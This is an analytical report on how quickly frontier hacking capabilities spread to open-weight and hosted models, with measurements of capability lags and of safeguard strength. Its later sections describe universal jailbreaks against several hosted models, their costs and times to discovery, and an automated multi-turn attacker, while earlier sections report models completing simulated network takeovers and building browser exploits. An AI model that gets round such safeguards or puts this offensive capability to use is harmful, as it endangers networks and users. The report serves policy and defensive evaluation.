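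A developer can catch up faster through distillation, which means training its own model to imitate a stronger model's answers. The developer needs only the text of those answers, as Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) explains, so it can distill a closed model through the ordinary hosted service. Ho guesses that distillation lets a developer approach a leading model's broad abilities with several times less computing, though probably not ten times less. For narrow skills, the reduction can be much larger.

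People disagree about how much distillation helped Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain why the model did well on general tests but poorly at hacking, since Fable 5's filters would have kept advanced hacking out of the answers Moonshot could collect.

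Others think distillation made less difference. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, argues that Fable 5 probably came out too late to affect Kimi K3. Distilled answers mostly help early on, when a model learns to imitate examples of good reasoning. Millidge (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, says the big gains come later, from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. DeepSeek had already shown that a model could learn to reason this way without distilled examples, though less efficiently. Millidge works at Zyphra, an AI company that also uses distillation, and so has direct experience of the method but also an interest in its reputation.

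GLM-5.3 is further evidence that cutting off distillation would not stop the spread of dangerous skills. It could build complete exploits even though Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from the public and put filters on Fable 5. Unless Z.ai got around those restrictions on a large scale, it must have developed most of this ability without distilling those models. *On Kimi K3 Its Capabilities and Related Discontents* notes that Kimi K3's preliminary overall score was exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models, which doesn't suggest a sudden jump from copying Fable. But earlier distillation may have helped produce that trend.

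Distillation can thus lead to an earlier open release. If it cut the cost in the worked example to a third, about $33 million, the rival with $50 million could start training as soon as it had enough of the stronger model's answers. The rival would still have to train its model, and Ho takes three months as a plausible length for a training run.

#### Theft

A thief who copied the weights of a new closed model could avoid even that delay and have the capability almost as soon as its developer. According to AMD (2026), the weights of Kimi K3 take up about 1.56 terabytes, which would fit on a portable drive. Pilz and colleagues name competitors, states and major terrorist groups as possible thieves.

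Stolen model weights could lead to mass access if someone publishes them, though a thief who wants an advantage over others has good reason to keep them secret. In 2017, hackers published a Windows exploit stolen from the US National Security Agency, and within months other attackers had used it to do billions of dollars of damage. A model's weights could also be stolen and published at any time after the first developer trains the model. Theft is therefore the route most likely to eliminate the warning period, and it is also the hardest to forecast.

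Of these routes, an open release is the most likely to determine when mass access begins. But if the rival first offers the model as a hosted service with weak safeguards, mass access begins with that service instead. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3 about 11 days before it published the weights.

### What does it cost to run a downloaded model?

Anyone could download Kimi K3 for free, but few people owned a machine that could run it. The model has 2.8 trillion weights, which have to fit in the processors' memory. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the weights takes 20 of them. Kimi K3 has 896 specialised parts, called experts, and uses only 16 of them for each token. This reduces the computing required but not the memory, because the next token may need different experts.

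Running Kimi K3 requires at least eight of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips, according to *Kimi K3*, a guide from the makers of vLLM, an open-source program for running models. Moonshot, the model's developer, recommends 64 or more processors for serving many users, according to the cloud company Northflank. An analyst quoted in Ji and Pedone's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* said that suitable equipment costs $4 million to $6 million per rack and that a company could not simply go and buy it.

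But people can rent the equipment. On 28 July 2026, within days of the weights' release, the cloud company Hyperstack had Kimi K3 running on 32 H100 chips for $64 an hour. An eight-hour session would cost $512, which someone with an ordinary income could afford, though setting up the cluster takes some skill. Pilz and colleagues suggest that cloud companies check who their customers are and watch for suspicious activity. These checks could stop some misuse of rented machines, but not misuse by people who own their hardware or use a provider that does not check.

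Most users don't need to rent a cluster, because a hosting company can run the model and share the cost among its customers. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that Moonshot did this itself, at prices well below those of the leading closed models. Once the weights are public, any other company can do the same and choose its own safeguards. Commey's model includes a delay between the release of weights and their effective use that varies by user. The delay may be short even without hosting for a large state agency with its own data centre, and hosting makes it short for almost everyone else.

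Running costs also fall. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming had fallen by a factor of five to ten each year. If that continued, work that costs $64 today would cost about $6 to $13 a year from now.

Part of the fall comes from smaller models that match larger ones. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that runs on a single 80-gigabyte chip. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting relevant to weapons, which is an indirect measure of danger.

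Small models still lose some abilities, especially on hard problems. When DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into one with 1.5 billion weights, the score on a standard mathematics test fell from 97% to 84%, and the score on a harder competition fell from 80% to 29%. Ho would be surprised if a model could be a hundred times smaller than its teacher and keep the same broad set of abilities. A version of Kimi K3 that runs on a laptop might therefore help with simple attacks long before it could help with the most difficult ones. Attackers would still need rented or hosted machines for those.

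## How soon do downloadable models match the best closed ones?

Most 2026 estimates put open-weight models three to seven months behind the best closed ones, but tests with secret questions put the lag at eight to ten months. Researchers have measured the lag most closely in hacking. An open-weight model came close to Claude Mythos Preview's ability to build exploits in about five months, but it probably did not come close at carrying out long attacks.

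### How researchers measure the lag

The simplest measurements of the lag use one test at a time. OpenAI's closed model o1-preview set new highs on several tests when it came out on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek's open-weight R1 passed some of those scores on 20 January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months.

One test covers few skills, so several groups combine many tests into an index. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6, according to Epoch AI. Gemini 3 Pro, a closed model that scored 153.5, had passed that level five months earlier. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) puts the average lag for the leading open-weight models since January 2026 at four months. Epoch's figure in October 2025 was three months.

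That increase may not be real. The gap in points grew only from about 7 to 8, and Tech Jacks Solutions gives the 90% confidence interval for the newer figure as 7 to 11. Epoch AI's scores also shift between editions. The same version of R1 had 139.6 points in the October data and 142.2 in May.

Using another index, published by the company Artificial Analysis, yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* calculated in June 2026 that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind. In December, Raschka used the company's scores to put Kimi K3.1 Pro, by then the best open-weight model, about three months behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American one, about six. A Mozilla report put Chinese models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

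CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was level with a closed model from six months earlier in overall ability and one from four months earlier in hacking. The assessment uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that takes into account how hard each task is.

AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, including 18 that a technically trained beginner could do and eight that required more than ten years' experience. It found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, matched the best closed models of four months earlier at every level of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro, also open-weight, matched one from five months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 was almost seven months behind. AISI thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to maximize their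 performance.

Other researchers rate hacking tasks by how long they take a human expert. In a study summarised in 4o4 AI's *Import AI 452*, the best models had an even chance of completing tasks that take an expert 3.2 hours. GLM-5, an earlier Z.ai model, was 5.7 months behind on this measure. Epoch also has a separate cyber index that combines about 15 hacking tests, most of them about building exploits. In October 2026, Barry reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 had the highest score of any open-weight model on this index, and that the best closed models had reached that score six to seven months earlier.

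The longest lags come from a 2026 comparison across 17 general benchmarks, nine with public questions and eight with private ones. It measured the lag at several scores on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, which gave about 110 measurements.

| Published | Measured by | What they compared | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General index | 3 months |
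| May 2026 | Edwards and Emberson | General index | 4 months |
| 2026 | 17-benchmark comparison | Public tests | 4–6 months |
| 2026 | 17-benchmark comparison | Private tests | 8–10 months |
| June 2026 | yaroslavvb | Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2, overall | 6 months |
| September 2026 | Mozilla | Chinese models | 4 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Artificial Analysis scores | 3 months |
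| 2026 | Study in 4o4 AI | Hacking, by length of task | 5.7 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2, hacking | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | 70 short hacking tasks | 4–5 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Simulated network attacks | Almost 7 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | Cyber index | 6–7 months |

These figures are for the largest open-weight models, which few people can run at home. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card trailed the best AI by up to a year.

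### Why the estimates differ

Public tests probably make open-weight models look better than they are. The questions can end up in a model's training data, and developers can tune their models to do well on them. GLM-5.2 scored 91% on GPQA Diamond, a public set of hard science questions, close to Mythos Preview's 93%. But on PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Mythos Preview 80%. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on an in-house software test that could not have leaked.

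Leaked questions may not explain the whole difference between public and private tests. In the 17-benchmark comparison, the three reasoning tests showed the longest lag, and all were private, so it is hard to tell whether the secrecy or the subject caused the longer lag. Testers who keep their questions private also tend to run open-weight models through outside hosts that promise to keep no data, and a badly configured host can make a model look weaker than it is.

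Combined scores can hide weak areas. In a test of whether models could follow the assembly of IKEA furniture from photographs, open-weight models were about seven months behind closed models, compared with four months on Epoch AI's general index that spring. The gap can be even larger on the one skill an attacker needs.

Developers also keep their newest closed models private for a time, so comparing only released models can make the lag look too short. If Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August, after the planned two weeks, that was 143 days (4.7 months) after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, but only 80 days (2.6 months) after the public could use Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class. The longer lag is the relevant one for preparation, since defenders could start work when Anthropic announced what Mythos Preview could do.

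The measured lag can also depend on the direction in which researchers count. They can count backward, from a new open-weight model to the release of the closed models it has just matched, or forward, from a closed model's release until an open-weight model matches it. For o1-preview and R1, both counts give 4.3 months. But if no open-weight model has matched a closed one yet, the forward count is unfinished. Averaging only the finished counts leaves out the slowest cases, so the average is too short. Counting backward avoids this error, but it measures only the last wait, and defenders can't tell from that how long the next one will be.

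The two counts can differ widely after a sudden advance. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend in hacking, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. If open-weight models had kept following the old trend four to seven months behind, as AISI's backward count suggested, they would have needed 11 to 14 months to match Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 came close to it at building exploits in about five months.

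Even if the lag in months stays constant, the gap in ability can grow. Between August 2025 and April 2026, the top score on Epoch's general index rose from 150 to 159, or about one point a month. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, so the rate had doubled. At the new rate, a three-month lag amounts to the same gap in points as a six-month lag did before.

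### Is the lag getting shorter?

The evidence conflicts on whether the lag is shrinking. AISI found that downloadable models trailed the best closed ones in hacking by 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and by 4 to 7 months in July 2026. On the Artificial Analysis index, yaroslavvb found that the lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and later fell to between 2 and 3.5 months. In the 17-benchmark comparison, however, the lag was shortest around January 2025, when R1 came out, and has grown since.

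The lag appears to shrink if the trend starts from DeepSeek's V3 and to grow if it starts from R1, though the two were released less than a month apart. The result also depends on the choice of tests, because leading models eventually score almost the same on older ones. On one set of competition mathematics problems, for example, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and Mythos Preview 99.5%. SemiAnalysis therefore divides the history into eras and uses the tests that mattered in each. The safest conclusion is that the lag has stayed under a year since late 2024, and that one strong release can shorten it by several months.

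### First success and reliable success

The lag between downloadable models and the best closed ones depends on how reliable an attack has to be, because a model that can carry out an attack once may still fail most of the time. AISI's "The Last Ones" is a 32-step simulated attack in which the model starts with access to a company network of about 20 machines and has to take it over. Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten attempts.

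AISI reported on 13 April 2026 that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one of its simulated attacks from start to finish, according to Citizen Hacker's *How long until Mythos-level capability is generally available?* In May, AISI reported that a newer version had finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, according to Shah's *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026). Epoch AI says this stronger version is the one Anthropic's partners received on 7 April. By July the best closed models were succeeding in six or seven of ten attempts.

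Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model known to finish. UK AISI and CAISI published its result on 23 July, four days before the latest planned release date for its weights. That date, 27 July, is 111 days after 7 April, so the lag to a first success was about 3.6 months. By then the lag to success in six of ten attempts had also reached that length, and Kimi K3 was far below that success rate.

One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%, so the average distance covered is better evidence that Kimi K3 was behind the most capable US models. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for those models and step 11 for GLM-5.2.

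An attacker can make up for low reliability by trying again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

At a success rate of 10%, an attacker needs 22 attempts for a 90% chance of success. At 65%, three are enough. Whether 22 attempts are affordable depends on the price of each, and AISI found open-weight models much cheaper than closed models of similar ability:

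| Model | Weights | Simulated attack, per run | Short task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | $85 | $15.17 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | $46 | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Closed | $85 | $12.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Open | $1.19 | $0.28 |

Each run could use up to 100 million tokens. AISI compared short-task prices for Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2, and for Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro, on tasks that both models in the pair always solved. It used the developers' advertised prices but ran the open-weight models elsewhere, so actual costs may differ.

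Twenty-two attempts at GLM-5.2's price would cost about $1,000, while three at Opus 4.6's price would cost $255, so an attack can cost more with the model that is cheaper per run. V4-Pro's runs cost almost nothing, but it did worse on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not among the best models at hacking.

Repetition would also work less well against a real company. The simulated network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers built in a path for the attack to follow. In a real network, the first failed attempt might alert the security staff. But an attacker who doesn't care which company they breach can try many companies once each, so a success rate of 10% may be enough.

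The security company Irregular saw a similar order of events on CyScenarioBench, its own set of multi-stage attacks. At the end of 2025, every publicly tested model scored zero. Closed models began to solve scenarios in early 2026, and Kimi K3 became the first open-weight model Irregular had seen do so. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* attributes the remaining gap more to poor reliability over long attacks than to missing knowledge. Kimi K3 also produced no confirmed results when Irregular asked it to look for new flaws in real software.

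### Has an open-weight model caught up with Mythos Preview?

GLM-5.3 has come closest to the best closed models, at least at building exploits. The July test of Kimi K3 on Chrome's JavaScript engine used ExploitBench, a benchmark developed at Carnegie Mellon University. It covers 41 flaws, and for each one a model can reach up to 16 milestones, from triggering a crash to running code of the attacker's choice. The score is the percentage of milestones reached.

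| Model | Weights | ExploitBench score |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 21–24% |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 38% |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 41% |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 54% |
| Mythos Preview | Closed | 57% |

The GLM-5.3 score is Z.ai's own, as given in ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026), while government testers measured the others. Those testers scored GLM-5.2 at 21% once and 24% another time, so a three-point difference between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview means little. Z.ai also reported that GLM-5.3 narrowly beat Anthropic's Mythos 5 on CyberGym, another hacking test. That is weaker evidence of parity, because Epoch AI suspects that the best models are already close to the highest possible score on CyberGym.

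The tests by Fasano and colleagues and the experiment with Firefox's unshipped fixes both support the ExploitBench result. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes a web page that GLM-5.3 built. Opening it in Firefox could have exposed every file on the user's computer, even if they clicked on nothing. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai had said only verified users would get the model's most sensitive hacking functions, but this experiment suggests that the public version kept much of the ability.

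GLM-5.3 is further behind in long attacks. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that in Irregular's tests, the model completed three of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, the best result the company had recorded for an open-weight model. Since GLM-5.3 never completed the other ten, its average success rate can't have been above 23%. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview averaged 29% on CyScenarioBench and Opus 4.8 averaged 17%. If Irregular used the same scenarios for GLM-5.3, it scored below Mythos Preview but may have matched Opus 4.8.

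Epoch's cyber index also suggests that GLM-5.3 had not fully caught up with Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 came out in late August, less than five months after Mythos Preview was announced in early April, but Barry found a lag of six to seven months. Counted back from August, that lag puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of January or February. It would reach back to Mythos Preview's announcement only if Barry counted from mid-October, when the analysis was published.

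By October 2026, GLM-5.3 had nearly matched Mythos Preview at turning known flaws into exploits, but probably not at long attacks. Lambert's claim that GLM-5.3 crosses the Mythos threshold "by all measures" is therefore too strong. Kimi K3.1 Pro may have come closer since, but these tests did not include it.

Z.ai advanced from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 in about two months. According to its description of *GLM-5.3*, both models use the same base model, and every gain came from further training. Z.ai says that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" during that training. A developer can therefore greatly improve a model's hacking ability without paying to train a new base model, and may not anticipate the improvement. GLM-5.3 is also much easier to run than Kimi K3. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives its size as 320 billion weights, about a ninth of Kimi K3's.

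### How good were the forecasts?

On 4 June 2026, Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, said that open-weight models might be only five to seven months behind the leading systems. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) presents this as a warning that open-weight models would soon match Mythos. Five to seven months after Mythos Preview's announcement fell between September and November. This estimate was close for building exploits, since GLM-5.3's weights came out at about the end of August. It may have been slightly too early for hacking as a whole, because Barry probably still found a gap in mid-October.

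The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, made a vaguer forecast. Its cyber security leaders warned on 22 June that AI models were only months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Open-weight models had not yet caught up with the best closed ones when Uren (2026) argued four days later, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that they had. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at the time, scored less than half of what Mythos Preview did on ExploitBench and on average got about a third of the way through The Last Ones. But Uren was only about two months early on exploit building, and had good reason to tell organisations to prepare.

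AISI was more careful in July, noting that its estimate of four to seven months did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large advances that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. That caution was reasonable, since GLM-5.3 repeated much of that advance surprisingly fast, within weeks.

### Biology

None of these estimates measures how well models could help someone make a biological weapon, and AISI warns against applying its hacking results to other abilities. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions and recorded how often the model answered and in how much detail. It did not record whether the answers were correct, so the results can't be used to estimate a lag in ability.

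General science tests are a poor substitute for tests of practical biology. GPQA Diamond includes biology, but the leading models all score above 90% on it, and answering exam questions is not the same as getting an experiment to work. In the most direct comparison, OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss-120b nearly matched the company's best closed model on practical biological knowledge. That suggests a short lag, but OpenAI built both models, and a rival without its methods and data might have needed longer.

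## Are safeguards on hosted models ready when the public gets access?

Safeguards are ready on some hosted models but not on others. In July 2026, testers found no general way past the safeguards of two leading hosted models, but got past those of two others for less than $300 each. Government experts have broken the safeguards of some well-defended models within hours. Anthropic made the public wait nine weeks for a model like Claude Mythos Preview while it built safeguards, but in the meantime OpenAI released a model that was about as good at attacking networks.

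### Layers of protection

Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests before anyone uses it. Once the model is in use, classifiers check requests and answers, and some hosts also monitor the model's reasoning before it answers. The host can later search its records for patterns of misuse and ban the accounts responsible. Trusted access lifts some of these restrictions for vetted customers.

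Anthropic combined several of these measures in Claude Fable 5. Its classifiers cover hacking, biology and chemistry, and distillation. When a classifier flags a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic also keeps all traffic to the model for 30 days, because some attacks become visible only across many requests. It added the distillation filter after finding large-scale attempts to copy Claude. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, Anthropic accused the Chinese company Alibaba of trying to extract Claude's abilities through almost 29 million exchanges.

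Several imperfect layers can add up to strong protection. If three layers each missed one harmful request in ten, and their misses were independent, only one in a thousand would get past all three. But attackers look for requests that every layer misses, and a method that reliably produces them is a universal jailbreak. Testers therefore have to attack the whole system, because they can't work out its strength from the strength of each layer.

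### How testers measure safeguards

The simplest measure is the attack success rate:

attack success rate = attempts that get harmful help / all attempts

The measured success rate of attacks depends heavily on which attacks the testers try. One of Anthropic's outside partners sent Fable 5 single requests for help with planning a cyberattack, developing exploits and evading defences. The model complied with none, even when the partner added any of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. This 0% success rate is weak evidence of how well the safeguards would hold against an attacker who has a new technique or works towards the goal over a long conversation.

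AISI measures how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. It counts a jailbreak as successful only if the jailbroken model's answers are nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards, since a jailbreak that garbles the answers is of little use to an attacker.

In its post *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to find a jailbreak that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as hacking. The estimate assumes the attacker uses a toolkit that automatically recombines the building blocks of known jailbreaks.

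Both measures give the effort needed to *find* a jailbreak, which somebody has to do only once. Anyone who learns the method can then use it until the host notices and blocks it. A safeguard that resists for seven hours may therefore be good enough if the host reacts within a day, but nearly worthless if the host takes months. Anthropic doubts that it can prevent every universal jailbreak, so its stated goal is to make them so slow and difficult to find that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale.

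A filter that blocked every request would have an attack success rate of zero, so testers also need to know the false alarm rate, the share of harmless requests that the filter blocks.

### Safeguards have improved, but unevenly

In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* summarised two years of tests. The institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it attacked, but finding them had become harder. An expert needed 10 minutes to get one leading model to answer requests about biological misuse by finding and applying a publicly known weakness. For another leading model, released six months later, an expert needed more than seven hours and had to invent a new jailbreak. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* calls this a roughly 40-fold improvement.

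That figure compares two models in one of the best-defended domains, so it doesn't measure the whole industry's rate of progress. AISI found that some equally recent systems could be jailbroken with basic, widely available methods, and that safeguards outside biology were often much easier to bypass. Some models answered certain harmful requests without any jailbreak. But AISI expected a novice to need far longer than its experts. It also cautioned that getting an answer from a model doesn't show that the answer is correct or that a novice could use it.

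More capable models do not automatically have better safeguards. AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, with how well they had resisted attackers in a public competition. GPQA scores explained only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). AISI thinks the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much a developer invests in them. If so, safeguards will not mature just because time passes and models improve, and their quality will vary between developers.

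In April 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 with safeguards that the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes as the company's strongest to date. AISI's experts still developed a universal jailbreak for it in six hours, The Decoder reports. The jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request that OpenAI had identified for the test, including tasks in which the model carries out many steps by itself. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

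AISI also found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before the launch of GPT-5.6, some of them within hours. The security vendor Penligent, citing OpenAI's documentation, reports that the jailbroken model seemed to keep its full ability on public hacking tests. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the specific attacks before release, but AISI expected further work to uncover similar ones.

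FAR.AI's tests in July 2026 covered four leading models from four companies. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the technical report, gives the number of universal jailbreaks found in the two weakest:

| Model | Developer | Universal jailbreaks found | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | 63 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 18 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 0 | More than $14,000 |
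| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 0 | More than $14,000 |

For hacking alone, Grok 4.5 cost only $24 to break.

The result for GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable GPT-5.6 model, seems to conflict with AISI's. One likely reason is that OpenAI had by then blocked the attacks AISI reported. Another is that FAR.AI's toolkit recombines known methods, while AISI's experts can invent new ones. If such an expert charged $300 an hour, six hours would cost $1,800, far less than $14,000. FAR.AI acknowledges that its main figures assume a low-effort attacker and that expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold for some models.

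FAR.AI's figures therefore better reflect what a person of ordinary skill would face, which is what matters for mass access. But ordinary users can use an expert's jailbreak if the expert publishes or sells it.

The results for Gemini and Grok are more worrying because they were avoidable. FAR.AI says every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack that other developers already defend against. So by July 2026, effective protection against unskilled attackers existed, but not every major provider used it. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 therefore lacked mature safeguards for any dangerous abilities they had. But FAR.AI tested the models' safeguards, not their abilities, so its results don't establish that either model could hack as well as Mythos Preview.

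### Nine weeks between Mythos Preview and Fable 5

Anthropic's release of its Mythos-class models is the clearest attempt so far to make access wait for safeguards. These were the main events in 2026:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview for selected partners only |
| 23 April | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
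| 12 June | US export controls lead Anthropic to shut off both models |
| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again; OpenAI previews GPT-5.6 to a small group |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces that it has paused general release of new frontier models |

Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to the partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders of critical software, but hoped to offer similar abilities to everyone once it had safeguards "strong enough to reliably prevent misuse". Under that wording, Anthropic would judge for itself when the safeguards were strong enough.

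OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public 16 days after that announcement. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos in AISI's simulated attacks on networks. It was weaker at building exploits, as its ExploitBench score showed. So although Anthropic withheld Mythos as a precaution, by 23 April the public had hosted access to a model with similar ability in network attacks. AISI had not been able to verify the final version of that model's safeguards.

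OpenAI also extended such abilities to its quick-answering Instant models when it released GPT-5.5 Instant on 5 May. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes it as the first Instant model that OpenAI treated as "High" capability in hacking and in biology and chemistry.

On 9 June, Anthropic decided that its safeguards were robust enough and released Fable 5. Axios noted in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* that less than three months earlier, the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. The change could mean that the safety work went quickly or that Anthropic relaxed its standard.

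Anthropic had a good deal of evidence for the first explanation. The bug bounty had found no universal jailbreak. Anthropic also ran an automated attacker that tried for up to 400 turns to get help with short hacking tasks, restarting or going back a few steps whenever a safeguard blocked it. Fable 5 resisted better than Anthropic's earlier public models. Most of the tasks were simple, and some were as basic as encrypting files on a remote server. Anthropic had not yet seen a successful jailbreak on more complex and realistic tasks. When testers did not try to get around the safeguards, the classifiers stopped the model from making any progress on hacking tasks.

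Anthropic released Fable 5 before AISI had finished looking for a way around its safeguards. AISI's partial progress was the best reason to doubt those safeguards, and Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing it. The result looks better than that for GPT-5.5, whose safeguards AISI fully bypassed in six hours, but we can't tell how much better without knowing how many hours AISI spent on Fable 5.

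Anthropic also had its safeguards ready sooner because it let them block more than necessary. It said it had tuned them cautiously to release the model "both safely and quickly", and that they were still stricter than ideal. A filter that stops attackers and lets nearly everyone else through would have taken longer to build.

The change was greatest in biology. Anthropic's earlier filters had blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but for Fable 5 the company sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. One reason was that Mythos-class models, including Mythos 5, had shown a skill that could help someone design a dangerous virus. In a test, they did better than specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a virus used to deliver gene therapy, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained them for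 the task.

### The export controls

Public access to Fable 5 lasted three days before the export controls ended it. The order barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own staff who were not US citizens, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). The Commerce Department issued it through an "Is Informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a licence. Digital Applied's *Fable 5 & Mythos Hit US Export Controls* (2026) describes this as the first use of the export control law against a commercial AI model, and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls it an escalation.

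According to the Center for AI Safety, the government imposed the controls over national security concerns after Amazon researchers reportedly got Fable 5 to search for software flaws. After the government lifted the controls, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Lutnick reportedly wrote in a letter that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in its models, notify the government of malicious activity, and collaborate on future releases.

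Anthropic called the bypass "narrow" and explained that its classifiers block more than clearly harmful requests, such as one for a chain of exploits. They also block ambiguous requests, such as one to find flaws, which might come from a defender. As a buffer, they block many requests that are probably harmless but look a little suspicious. A jailbreak can unlock requests in this buffer without unlocking the dangerous ones. Anthropic considered every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June to be of this minor kind.

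Anthropic supported this with its finding that weaker models could identify the same flaws. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. All eight other models Anthropic tried could do the same, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5.

Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the bypass gave attackers nothing new, and outsiders could check it because the models were publicly available. But the safeguards still failed to block behaviour that Anthropic had meant them to block. After learning of this gap, officials could reasonably worry about a larger one, but a complete shutdown was a severe response to a bypass that exposed no special ability. Anthropic says government testers at CAISI later examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

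The dispute was hard to settle partly because companies and governments had no common standard for the severity of a jailbreak. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score each jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take the user beyond what existing tools can already do?
- For how many different attack tasks does it work?
- How much effort does it take to turn it into a real attack?
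- How easily can someone find or obtain it?

If Anthropic's comparison is right, the Amazon bypass would score very low on the first question. AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 would score high on the second because it worked on every malicious request in the test.

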